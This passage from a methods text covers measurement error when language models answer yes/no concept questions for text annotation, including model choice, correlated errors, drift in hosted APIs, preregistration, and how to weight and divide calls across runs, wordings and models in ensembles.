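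Suppose 60% of people would call a text formal. Two people chosen at random agree about it with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. A model that gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. But in a collection of 100 such texts, the model would call all of them formal, while the average person would call only 60 formal.

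A better reference for such texts is the share of people who answer yes. If $p_i$ is that share for text $i$ and $v_i$ is the value stored in the feature, the average error over $n$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-p_i)^2.$$

If 60% of people call a text formal, storing a 1 gives a squared error of 0.16 and storing a 0 gives 0.36. Only a graded value, in this case 0.6, gives zero error. The model's probability of "yes" could serve as this value, but it measures how likely the model is to produce that word, and it can be close to 0 or 1 even when people disagree. Researchers can test whether it matches human answers by checking whether about 60% of people say yes to texts for which the model's probability is about 0.6.

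Estimating the share of people who give an answer takes more annotators than finding the majority answer. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five people per text has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 25 people still has a standard error of 10. Averaging graded ratings also hides disagreement. On *SCRIBE*'s scale, an average of 3 could come from eight people who all chose 3, or from four who chose 0 and four who chose 6.

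*ACORN* uses a replacement test like that of Omar and colleagues to check whether a model's ratings fall within the range of human opinion. If Krippendorff's alpha falls when the model replaces a person, the model departs from human judgment, as Gemma-2 did on all but three of the criteria. If alpha stays the same, the model's ratings fit in with people's. If alpha rises, the model also leans towards the majority view. Such a model suits researchers who want the most common answer, but may not suit those who want to preserve minority readings.

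Some splits between annotators reflect inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. In the drug-discovery study, weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement, averaged 0.69 between an annotator's first and second answers and 0.59 between different annotators. People therefore disagreed with each other only somewhat more than with themselves, so much of the apparent diversity was probably inconsistency. Asking some annotators the same question twice shows how much of a split is stable enough to be worth reproducing.

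A researcher who needs only a base rate can leave the ambiguous texts undecided. If 100 of 1,000 texts clearly mention time and another 50 are ambiguous, the base rate lies between 10% and 15%. *Observational Equivalence* proposes similar bounds and uses disagreement among models to estimate how much ambiguity remains. This method doesn't require many human answers to each text, but it will miss an ambiguous text if all the models give the same answer.

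## The choice of answering model as a hidden parameter

Two models can agree with people equally often and still disagree with each other about many texts. The same list of concept questions therefore produces a different embedding for each model that answers it. The notation $v_Q(x)$ hides this, because it mentions only the questions $Q$ and the text $x$. A complete version would be

$$v_{Q,p,m}(x),$$

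with $p$ for the prompt and $m$ for the answering model, as before. Someone who has only the published questions can build an embedding with the same labels, but its numbers may differ from the original's.

### Similar predictions from different answers

Benara and colleagues asked two models of similar size the same lists of questions. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses on stories outside the training data.

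| Questions | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 8B, worked examples | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 376 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| 518 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| 674 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.116 |

With all 674 questions, the correlation was 0.105 for Mistral and 0.112 for LLaMA. Adding 298 questions to the shortest list raised Mistral's correlation by only 0.001, less than switching to LLaMA did. Model choice can make a larger difference to agreement with people. Under one prompt in *SCRIBE*, single models ranged from 0.589 to 0.737.

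Benara and colleagues did not publish how often the two models gave the same answer, and this can't be inferred from the prediction scores, because the researchers fitted new weights for each model. The 29 questions include "Does the sentence include dialogue?" and "Does the input include dialogue between characters?" Suppose model A says yes to the first question for any quoted speech, and to the second only when two people talk to each other, while model B does the reverse. The models then disagree on both questions whenever only one person speaks, but ridge regression would swap the two weights and make exactly the same predictions.

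The scores put almost no limit on the disagreement. By the formula used earlier for *SCRIBE*'s ratings, two sets of predictions that correlate with a measured brain response at 0.105 and 0.112 could have any correlation with each other from −0.98 to almost 1.

The choice of answering model matters most when researchers interpret the weights. Benara and colleagues mapped where in the brain each question had a large weight, and for their example questions the maps were highly consistent across the participants they compared. But the predictors for all participants used answers from the same models, so this consistency is not evidence that another answering model would produce the same maps.

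### The distilled classifier as another answering model

The small network that imitates the language model gives its own answers, so it is an answering model too. Benara and colleagues trained it on LLaMA-3 8B's answers to about 123,000 story fragments. On the test stories it matched 88.5% of LLaMA's answers, so about 78 of the 674 answers per fragment differed. Yet it predicted brain responses almost as well, with a correlation of 0.113 against 0.114. The 0.113 figure uses the network's probabilities, and its yes/no answers scored 0.111. Using probabilities instead of yes/no answers lowered the score for one participant from 0.124 to 0.118 and raised it for another from 0.136 to 0.142.

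Benara and colleagues explain that each prediction draws on many questions and fragments, so individual errors matter less. That doesn't help a reader who looks up one feature of one fragment. The 88.5% may also overstate how well the network performs if most answers are "no", as they were for Sun and colleagues' classifiers. A kappa for each question would show which features the network had learned. Anyone who publishes features from such a classifier should name the classifier, its teacher and the texts it learned from, since a network trained on podcast stories may answer differently on medical notes.

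### Equal accuracy, opposite conclusions

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with fixed prompts and no random sampling. Even among models with more than 60% accuracy, pairs gave different answers to 16–38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of GPQA questions. Both tests are multiple-choice, so two models can disagree even when both are wrong. That cannot happen with yes/no questions, so the rates do not apply directly to them.

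How errors affect a research finding depends on where they fall. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom received a new antibiotic. The concept question was whether a patient's notes mention an adverse event such as a rash. About 50% of the treated patients and 30% of the others had such an event.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Errors | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
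|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% of all labels, at random | 0.62 |
| 2 | 94% | Misses 25% of events in treated patients, 1% in others | 0.37 |
| 3 | 94% | Misses 3% of events in treated patients, 30% in others | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the true effect. If $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_0$ are the average errors (stored value minus true value) in the treated and untreated groups, then

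$$\text{measured difference}=\text{true difference}+(\bar e_1-\bar e_0).$$

Annotator 2 misses events mainly in treated patients, which lowers the estimated difference to less than 8 percentage points, when the true difference is about 20. Annotator 3's errors raise the estimate to about 27. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish the two annotators.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils. The programme's estimated effect on pupils' social studies essays was 0.44 when humans scored them, but between 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) and 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) when models did. Agreement with the human graders did not predict which model would come closest to their result. Gemma-3-27B came closest, even though its scores correlated less with the graders' scores (0.65) than Gpt-oss-120B's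 did (0.73).

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original human labels indicated that it does, as did labels from Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result. Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments. This much disagreement suggests that the models applied different criteria for what counts as attributing news to someone, and a more precise definition might have reduced those differences.

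### How often the choice leads to a wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this risk on a much larger scale. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million annotations. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is the hypothesis that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

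The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for those with about one billion parameters. This rate is the average of the error rates on hypotheses where human labels show a difference and on those where they show none. Always reporting "no difference" would also give a rate of 50%, so the smallest models did no better than that. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The tested models are well behind current ones, so the rates are probably lower in work done today.

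The researchers also looked for factors that predict a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors explained 15.4% of the variation, which divides as follows.

| Factor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Annotation task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the threshold for significance | 10.2% |
| The model's accuracy on the task | 7.7% |
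| Model | 2.5% |
| Interactions of accuracy with task and model | 2.0% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.1% |
| Detailed or brief instructions | 0.01% |

Prompts may matter more than the last two rows suggest, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt contained worked examples and how detailed it was, and so could not detect the effect of a particular wording. It also held accuracy constant, which removes any benefit a better prompt brings by making the labels more accurate. The model's small share has a similar explanation, since two models can each reach wrong conclusions on 31% of the hypotheses without being wrong about the same ones.

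Changing the model and prompt could create or reverse a finding for most hypotheses. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it for 68.3% of the hypotheses. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false discovery for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a difference. A reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot tell whether the researcher tried others.

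High agreement among human annotators did not predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions. But Baumann and colleagues had already removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so many tasks had perfect agreement and there was little variation to study. Because of this filtering, ambiguous texts cannot explain most of the wrong conclusions.

Their tests of 21 ways to reduce the risk gave mixed results. Using 100 human labels and no model answers cut false discoveries to around 10%. Adding uncorrected model answers for the remaining texts raised the rate to between 30% and 38%. Two statistical methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, use a human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the model's bias. They reduced false discoveries to about the level of human labels alone, but the share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with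 the uncorrected mixture. Choosing the most accurate model on the human-labelled sample lowered the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

With 1,000 human labels and no model answers, about 20% of conclusions were still wrong, the best overall result. But the comparison favours human labels because the "correct" conclusion came from the full set of those labels, and the sample could make up as much as 70% of that set.

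### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, which makes agreement between two of them weaker evidence that their answer is right. On one collection of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of shared errors, 87%, and a majority vote of its 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

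Some of these errors may be in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same mistake, which would also make accurate models look more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. The sample had only 46 questions in common, and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significantly greater than chance.

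For yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the useful figure is how often both models are wrong about the same text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For yes/no answers with error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, and a share $e_{AB}$ of texts that both models get wrong, this becomes

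$$\frac{e_{AB}}{e_A+e_B-e_{AB}}.$$

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of the texts. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of the texts and the measure is 5%. The models agree on 82% of the texts, and about one in 80 of their shared answers is wrong. If both are wrong on 6% of the texts, the measure rises to 43%. Agreement rises to 92%, but about one in 15 of the shared answers is wrong. Two models can therefore agree more often while their shared answers are less likely to be correct.

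Disagreement between models remains a useful sign of ambiguity, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found, but texts on which all models agree still need some human checks.

### Models that change under the same name

Naming the model is not always enough, because the company that hosts it can change it. According to Camuffo and colleagues, an update may alter the model's weights, the way it splits text into tokens, hidden default instructions, and the software that runs it. Any of these changes can shift the margin between "yes" and "no".

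To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models. Their method can detect a single step of further training, so many of these changes may have flipped very few yes/no answers. Tracking a model this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but fewer than a quarter of the models they could reach on one large service returned the necessary probabilities.

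Evidence is mixed on how much a model's answers change over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In contrast, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) repeated 14 annotation tasks with GPT-4 after about six months, and accuracy rose by only 0.007. But individual answers can change even when accuracy is steady. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months and found that one model's error jumped within a day, after its provider changed the service in November 2024.

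A model's behavior may change even under a fixed version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the dated version "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" in May and June 2026. An effect that appeared in all eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight in June. The researchers blame an unannounced update, but exact zeros could also come from a fault elsewhere in the experiment.

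It is also hard to predict which answers an update will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that a model would start to fail on particular programming problems. A signal based on changes in probability worked much better for one update of the Qwen family than for the next. Researchers therefore have to repeat some of their questions after an update.

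Borderline texts are best for detecting a change in the model. At temperature $T$, the probability of "yes" is $\sigma(m/T)$, where $m$ is the margin. At a temperature of 0.1, raising the margin by 0.05 moves an exactly tied text from 50% to 62%, but has no visible effect on a text with a margin of 2. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use this principle to monitor models without access to their probabilities. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature, keep those that produce more than one output, and later check whether the mix of outputs has changed. Such inputs were easy to find for most of the 131 hosted models they tried.

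For a set of concept questions, a researcher can keep one panel of borderline texts to detect that something has changed and a random panel to estimate how many stored answers the change affects. As with rewordings, the researcher needs to compare the flip rate between dates with the flip rate under plain repetition, here two runs on the same day. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that repeated runs of a single version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

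### What to record

Besides the prompt with its definitions, the model version, the settings and the time of each call, a record of question-answer features should include:

- the company or computer that ran the model
- for a downloadable model, the exact file, its numerical precision and the software that ran it
- the number of questions and texts per request, and the rule that turns a reply into a stored value
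- every model and prompt that the researcher tried, and the reason for the final choice
- the answers themselves

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label texts for six concepts under competing definitions. Swapping the definition always changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing it. If the prompt gives no definition, each answering model may use its own.

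Publishing the model's answers would allow others to repeat the analysis even after the model has disappeared. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that old versions of commercial models can be hard to recover. The answers take up little space, since the 104 million yes/no answers behind the largest version of QA-Emb would fit into 13 megabytes at one bit each. Extending the features to new texts still requires the original model, so a downloadable one is the safer choice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that users of hosted models run a fixed set of tests before they adopt an update.

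### Testing a finding on another model

The simplest test is to repeat the analysis on the same texts and prompts with a second model, preferably one from another company that is about as accurate on human-labelled texts. Comparing the two models' answers question by question shows which features depend on the model. The researcher can then fit new weights to the second model's answers and check whether the finding keeps its direction and approximate size. A stricter test applies the old weights to the new answers, because refitting can hide differences between the models, as in the example of the two questions about dialogue. If the old weights still work, the two embeddings are interchangeable for that purpose.

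A researcher can still search for a second model that happens to agree. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the researcher register the prompts, the analysis and the rules for choosing a model, then run the test on the first suitable model released afterwards. During the period they studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

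The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 set-ups. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. They counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written in a given set-up. There were 23 false findings, and the next model released did not repeat 17 of them (73.9%). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time with a basic prompt, but 13 when given them in batches of ten. The next model released labelled none in the same batches.

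In the other task, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, and the true share of cases with fewer calories on the second day was about 50%. A false finding was a share of at least 53%, and 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not carry over. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random guessing on 100 diary pairs reaches 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false findings would disappear by chance. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, Thomas and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven false findings disappeared with the next model.

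The method did not suppress real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test with the same model did. A real finding can still fail on a new model that misreads the concept, and a false one can pass if both models make the same error. Having people label a sample of texts from each compared group, including some on which the models agree, can help tell these cases apart.

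## Combining answers from several wordings, runs and models

A researcher who has asked a second model or tried a second wording can also include the extra answers in the feature itself. Combining answers reduces only the errors that differ between them. Running one prompt ten times doesn't correct for an odd wording, and even ten different wordings don't correct for a single model's idea of the concept.

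### Repeated runs

In self-consistency voting, a researcher sends a model the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0, lets it reason step by step each time, and keeps only the most common final answer. This removes only the random draw, $\varepsilon$. The method became standard for mathematics problems, where correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than wrong ones do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and later evidence that the gain shrinks as models improve.

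Repeated runs help much less when a model answers a concept question in one word than when it reasons first. Without reasoning, every run draws from almost the same probability of "yes", so the majority answer over many runs is the more probable one, which a single call at temperature 0 also returns. If the provider reports probabilities, one call also gives the probability of "yes", which a hundred runs would only estimate. Repeated runs are worth paying for mainly when the model reasons before it answers, or when the researcher wants a graded value and cannot see the probabilities.

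Voting also makes a model more consistently wrong on texts that it usually gets wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, as runs are added, accuracy approaches the share of items for which the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 850 texts and 30% of the time on another 150. A single run gets 81% of the answers right. A vote over many runs gets 85% right, but it gets the 150 harder texts wrong almost every time.

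### The effective number of answers

Extra answers add less when the members of an ensemble make the same errors. Let $u_j$ be the error of answer $j$, meaning its difference from the correct value. Suppose that all $k$ errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of them has the correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar u)=\frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

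With independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$, so the $k$ answers are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Error correlation $\rho$ | 3 answers count as | 10 answers count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many answers the researcher adds. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same lower limit for right-or-wrong votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

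Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that all members share. If every member's rating is one point too low, so is the average. The correlation $\rho$ does not reflect this bias either, because adding a constant to all of a member's errors leaves the correlation unchanged. An ensemble can therefore have a high effective number and still be wrong by the same amount on every text.

The reliability of averaged human ratings came from the Spearman–Brown formula, $R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$, which applies to any ensemble whose members' ratings correlate at $r$. For words shown alone in *SCRIBE*'s human study, a reliability of 0.40 for one person becomes $3.2/3.8=0.84$ for eight, the value the researchers report. The two figures agree partly because both come from the same breakdown of the variance. But the researchers also split the eight raters into two groups of four and correlated the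 groups' averages, and the resulting noise ceilings differed by no more than 0.005. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 people per word without a sentence and 25 to 29 with one.

A high correlation between members raises $R_k$ but lowers $k_{\text{eff}}$. The two formulas are consistent because $r$ is a correlation between ratings and $\rho$ is a correlation between errors. Spearman–Brown treats everything the members share as signal, which is reasonable for people who rate independently and whose average defines the correct answer. For language models that share misconceptions, it measures how stable the average is but not how close it is to the truth.

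### Several wordings

A paraphrase ensemble averages a model's answers to several wordings of one concept question. The text, the answer format and the rest of the prompt stay fixed. Averaging reduces the effect of the wording, $w$. At a temperature above 0, it also reduces the effect of the random draw, because each wording gets its own run.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* tested majority votes across wordings on 500 questions that a model had to sort by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. It used 20 wordings of the instruction at temperature 0. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy under a single wording ranged from 55% to 81%, and two wordings produced the same label 71% of the time on average. Agreement rose to nearly 90% between votes over five wordings and to 95% between votes over ten. Voting over ten wordings also raised accuracy by about 9%, but took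 ten times as many model calls. The spread in agreement shrank most between one wording and three, so a small ensemble brings much of the benefit.

The 95% agreement figure may be inflated. If the study drew its groups of ten at random from the same 20 wordings, two groups would share five wordings on average, and that overlap alone would raise agreement. The overlap does not inflate the gain in accuracy. Voting would not help much with the study's other task, rating the truth of political statements, where exact accuracy was only about 30%. The study warns that voting can reinforce answers that are consistently wrong.

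*Model Capability Dominates* reports that assigning different strategies to different attempts, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help in competition mathematics. A yes/no question about a text allows even fewer strategies, so the reason to paraphrase it is to reduce the influence of any single wording rather than to prompt different lines of reasoning.

### Several models

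Averaging over models reduces the effect of $m$. The researcher gives each model the same prompts, converts the answers to the same scale and averages them. *SCRIBE* does this with four open models.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with earlier human ratings of 535 words | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Mean squared error on the same words | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.07 |
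| Share of noise ceiling, no sentence | 57% | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Share of noise ceiling, weakening sentence | 65% | 68% | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| Share of noise ceiling, strengthening sentence | 67% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| Average rating, no sentence (people: 3.23) | 1.60 | 2.27 | 2.32 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

The average had the highest correlation in every condition. Its lead was largest with the strengthening sentences, where the four models performed about equally well. Without a sentence, Mistral was much weaker than the others, and the average beat the 70B model by only one point.

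The models' shared errors held the gain down. If $k$ sets of ratings have the same spread, correlate with people's at $v$ and correlate with each other at $\bar r$, their average correlates with people's ratings at

$$v\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}}.$$

The four single models averaged a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings. If they agreed with each other only through what they share with people, $\bar r$ would be $0.68^2=0.46$ and the ensemble would reach 0.88. The ensemble actually reached 0.77, which implies an $\bar r$ of about 0.7. Noise in the human ratings explains a little of the extra agreement, but most of it must come from errors that the models share.

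The last row of the table shows that averaging does not remove a bias the models share. All four models rated the words lower than people did, so their average was also too low. Adding a fifth model with the same tendency would not help. On the new ratings of words shown without a sentence, Qwen alone had a smaller squared error than the ensemble (2.35 against 2.59), which the researchers attribute to its scale being closer to people's. A linear adjustment can correct such an offset in ratings, and reversed questions can partly counter a tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

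Newer models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People's errors overlapped less, since ten human labels were equivalent to 4 to 6 independent ones by a rough estimate.

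Ambiguity does not explain the result. Kohli's sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority answer to such an item is not always the only defensible one. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes counted as only 2.7. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because pairs from the same family were only slightly more alike in their errors than other pairs.

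*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares variation between runs with variation between models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around that model's average for each item. But the errors in two models' averages correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme items were given less weight. On such a task, averaging removes each model's run-to-run noise but leaves most of the error.

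### When a vote loses to one good model

In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best model outscored the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports 84.3% for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer.

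Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found the opposite on a task much closer to concept questions. Models read a product description and decided whether it supports a stated attribute, such as the colour silver, contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models each answered with three prompts, giving 21 votes for each of 12,726 products. The majority vote was right 95.0% of the time, and no single combination of model and prompt did better. The errors correlated at 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

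The comparison somewhat favours the vote because an expert reviewed only the 11% of cases in which the vote contradicted the product's original label. The researchers accepted the other labels as correct. But when an expert audited 400 of these accepted cases, only 3% were overturned, so the reference labels are mostly accurate.

Whether a vote helps depends on how unequal the members are and how much their errors overlap. Let the typical error of a weaker model be $\lambda$ times that of a better one. The plain average of the two beats the better model only if

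$$1+\lambda^2+2\rho\lambda<4.$$

Averaging two models' answers with equal weight improves on the better model alone only if the weaker model's typical error is not too much larger. The limit is 73% larger when the models' errors are independent, 30% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 11% at a correlation of 0.8. Adding a mediocre model to a good one that makes similar mistakes can therefore reduce accuracy. When Kohli removed one model at a time from the panel, six of the nine removals improved the panel's accuracy.

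Without labelled texts, a researcher can't tell which model is best, but a vote across models at least protects against picking a bad one. A researcher who has labels should compare the best model with the vote on the same texts.

### Weighted votes

Giving more accurate members more weight can improve the vote. If the members err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is correct, the best weight for a member with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A model with 90% accuracy then gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 70% gets 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three.

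The accuracies can be estimated from labelled texts or from the votes themselves. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora et al., 2022) put each task to a model as several differently worded questions and estimated the weights from how the answers agreed, without human labels. The older Dawid–Skene method starts from the majority labels, estimates each member's error rates against them, recalculates the labels with those rates, and repeats. It assumes that members err independently given the true answer, so if six of nine models share a misconception, it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

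In Kohli's main test, weights based on labelled texts raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. The largest gain on any of the four collections was less than one point. Camuffo and colleagues recommend Dawid–Skene or a similar method when agreement between models is low (kappa below 0.6). Weights may still help a panel that contains a very weak member, as in *SynthAVE*, where the accuracy of the model families ranged from 76% to 93%, but they cannot add information that every member lacks.

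### Keeping the average or rounding it

A researcher can store an ensemble's average, such as 0.6, or round it to 0 or 1. The table compares the two options for a text on which a given share of all possible wordings would get a "yes". Two hypothetical researchers each draw five wordings at random, and the typical gap is the root-mean-square difference between the values they store.

| Share of wordings that get "yes" | Two single answers differ | Two rounded votes differ | Typical gap, rounded | Typical gap, averaged |
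|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6% | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 50% | 48% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Rounding the average to yes or no works well for clear texts, because it removes the occasional stray answer. For a text near the boundary, a vote of five is hardly more stable than a single answer, while the average shifts less when an answer flips. A linear predictor can usually use the average. Similarly, the probabilities from Benara and colleagues' small classifier did slightly better overall than its yes/no answers. But a graded value can also leak information unrelated to the concept, as Feng and colleagues warned.

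Yes-or-no answers should be averaged first and rounded to "yes" or "no" only at the end. Suppose a model answers three wordings of a question three times each, and "yes" wins by 2 to 1 under two wordings but loses by 3 to 0 under the third. Taking the majority of the three majorities gives "yes", although only four of the nine answers were "yes". Camuffo and colleagues combine answers in stages, first over runs, then wordings, then models. Averaging at each stage preserves the size of each majority and gives each model the same weight, even if some produced fewer valid replies. For ratings, they also standardise each prompt's scores before averaging, so that a prompt with widely spread scores does not dominate.

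Rounding also hides disagreement between the models, and labels tend to be less reliable when the models disagree. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. In *SynthAVE*'s audit, the expert overturned none of 100 unanimous labels and 4% of 300 labels on which the models had split. A researcher can send the split texts to human annotators or leave them out of a sensitive analysis. The size of the split is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree, since the two correlated at 0.30 in Kohli's data.

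A value of 0.5 can also mean that the wordings have different meanings. If half of them ask whether a text mentions time and half ask whether it gives a specific date, "It took forever" gets 0.5 and looks like a borderline case, although the answer is clearly yes to the first question and no to the second. The feature then measures a blend of two concepts, and its label doesn't describe either of them.

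Loose paraphrases can cause this without anyone noticing. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written. The first two questions got practically the same answers, but the answers to the third differed from them by 12 to 13 percentage points. A researcher might have accepted all three as ways of asking which plan is better.

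Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires every prompt variant to measure the same thing and to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning fixed. Storing the individual answers lets researchers check whether the variants measure the same thing. If one wording's answers differ from the rest on many texts, and nearly always in the same direction, that wording probably sets a different standard. Disagreement that comes from different wordings on different texts suggests that those texts are borderline.

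### Dividing a fixed number of calls

With $M$ models, $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each combination, a text costs $B=MWR$ calls. Messing and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits brand recommendations by language models, both divide the variance from each source by the number of models, prompts or runs over which the researcher averages. Applied to one feature of one text, this gives

$$V=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{MW}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{MWR}.$$

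The four variances describe how much the answer changes with the model, with the wording, with the particular combination of the two, and between identical runs.

The last term equals $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/B$ however the researcher divides the calls. Extra runs do nothing for the other terms, while extra models or wordings shrink them. So each prompt should run only once per text, as long as other suitable wordings or models are available at the same price. With $R=1$, the third term is fixed as well, and $V$ is smallest when

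$$\frac{M}{W}=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_w^2}.$$

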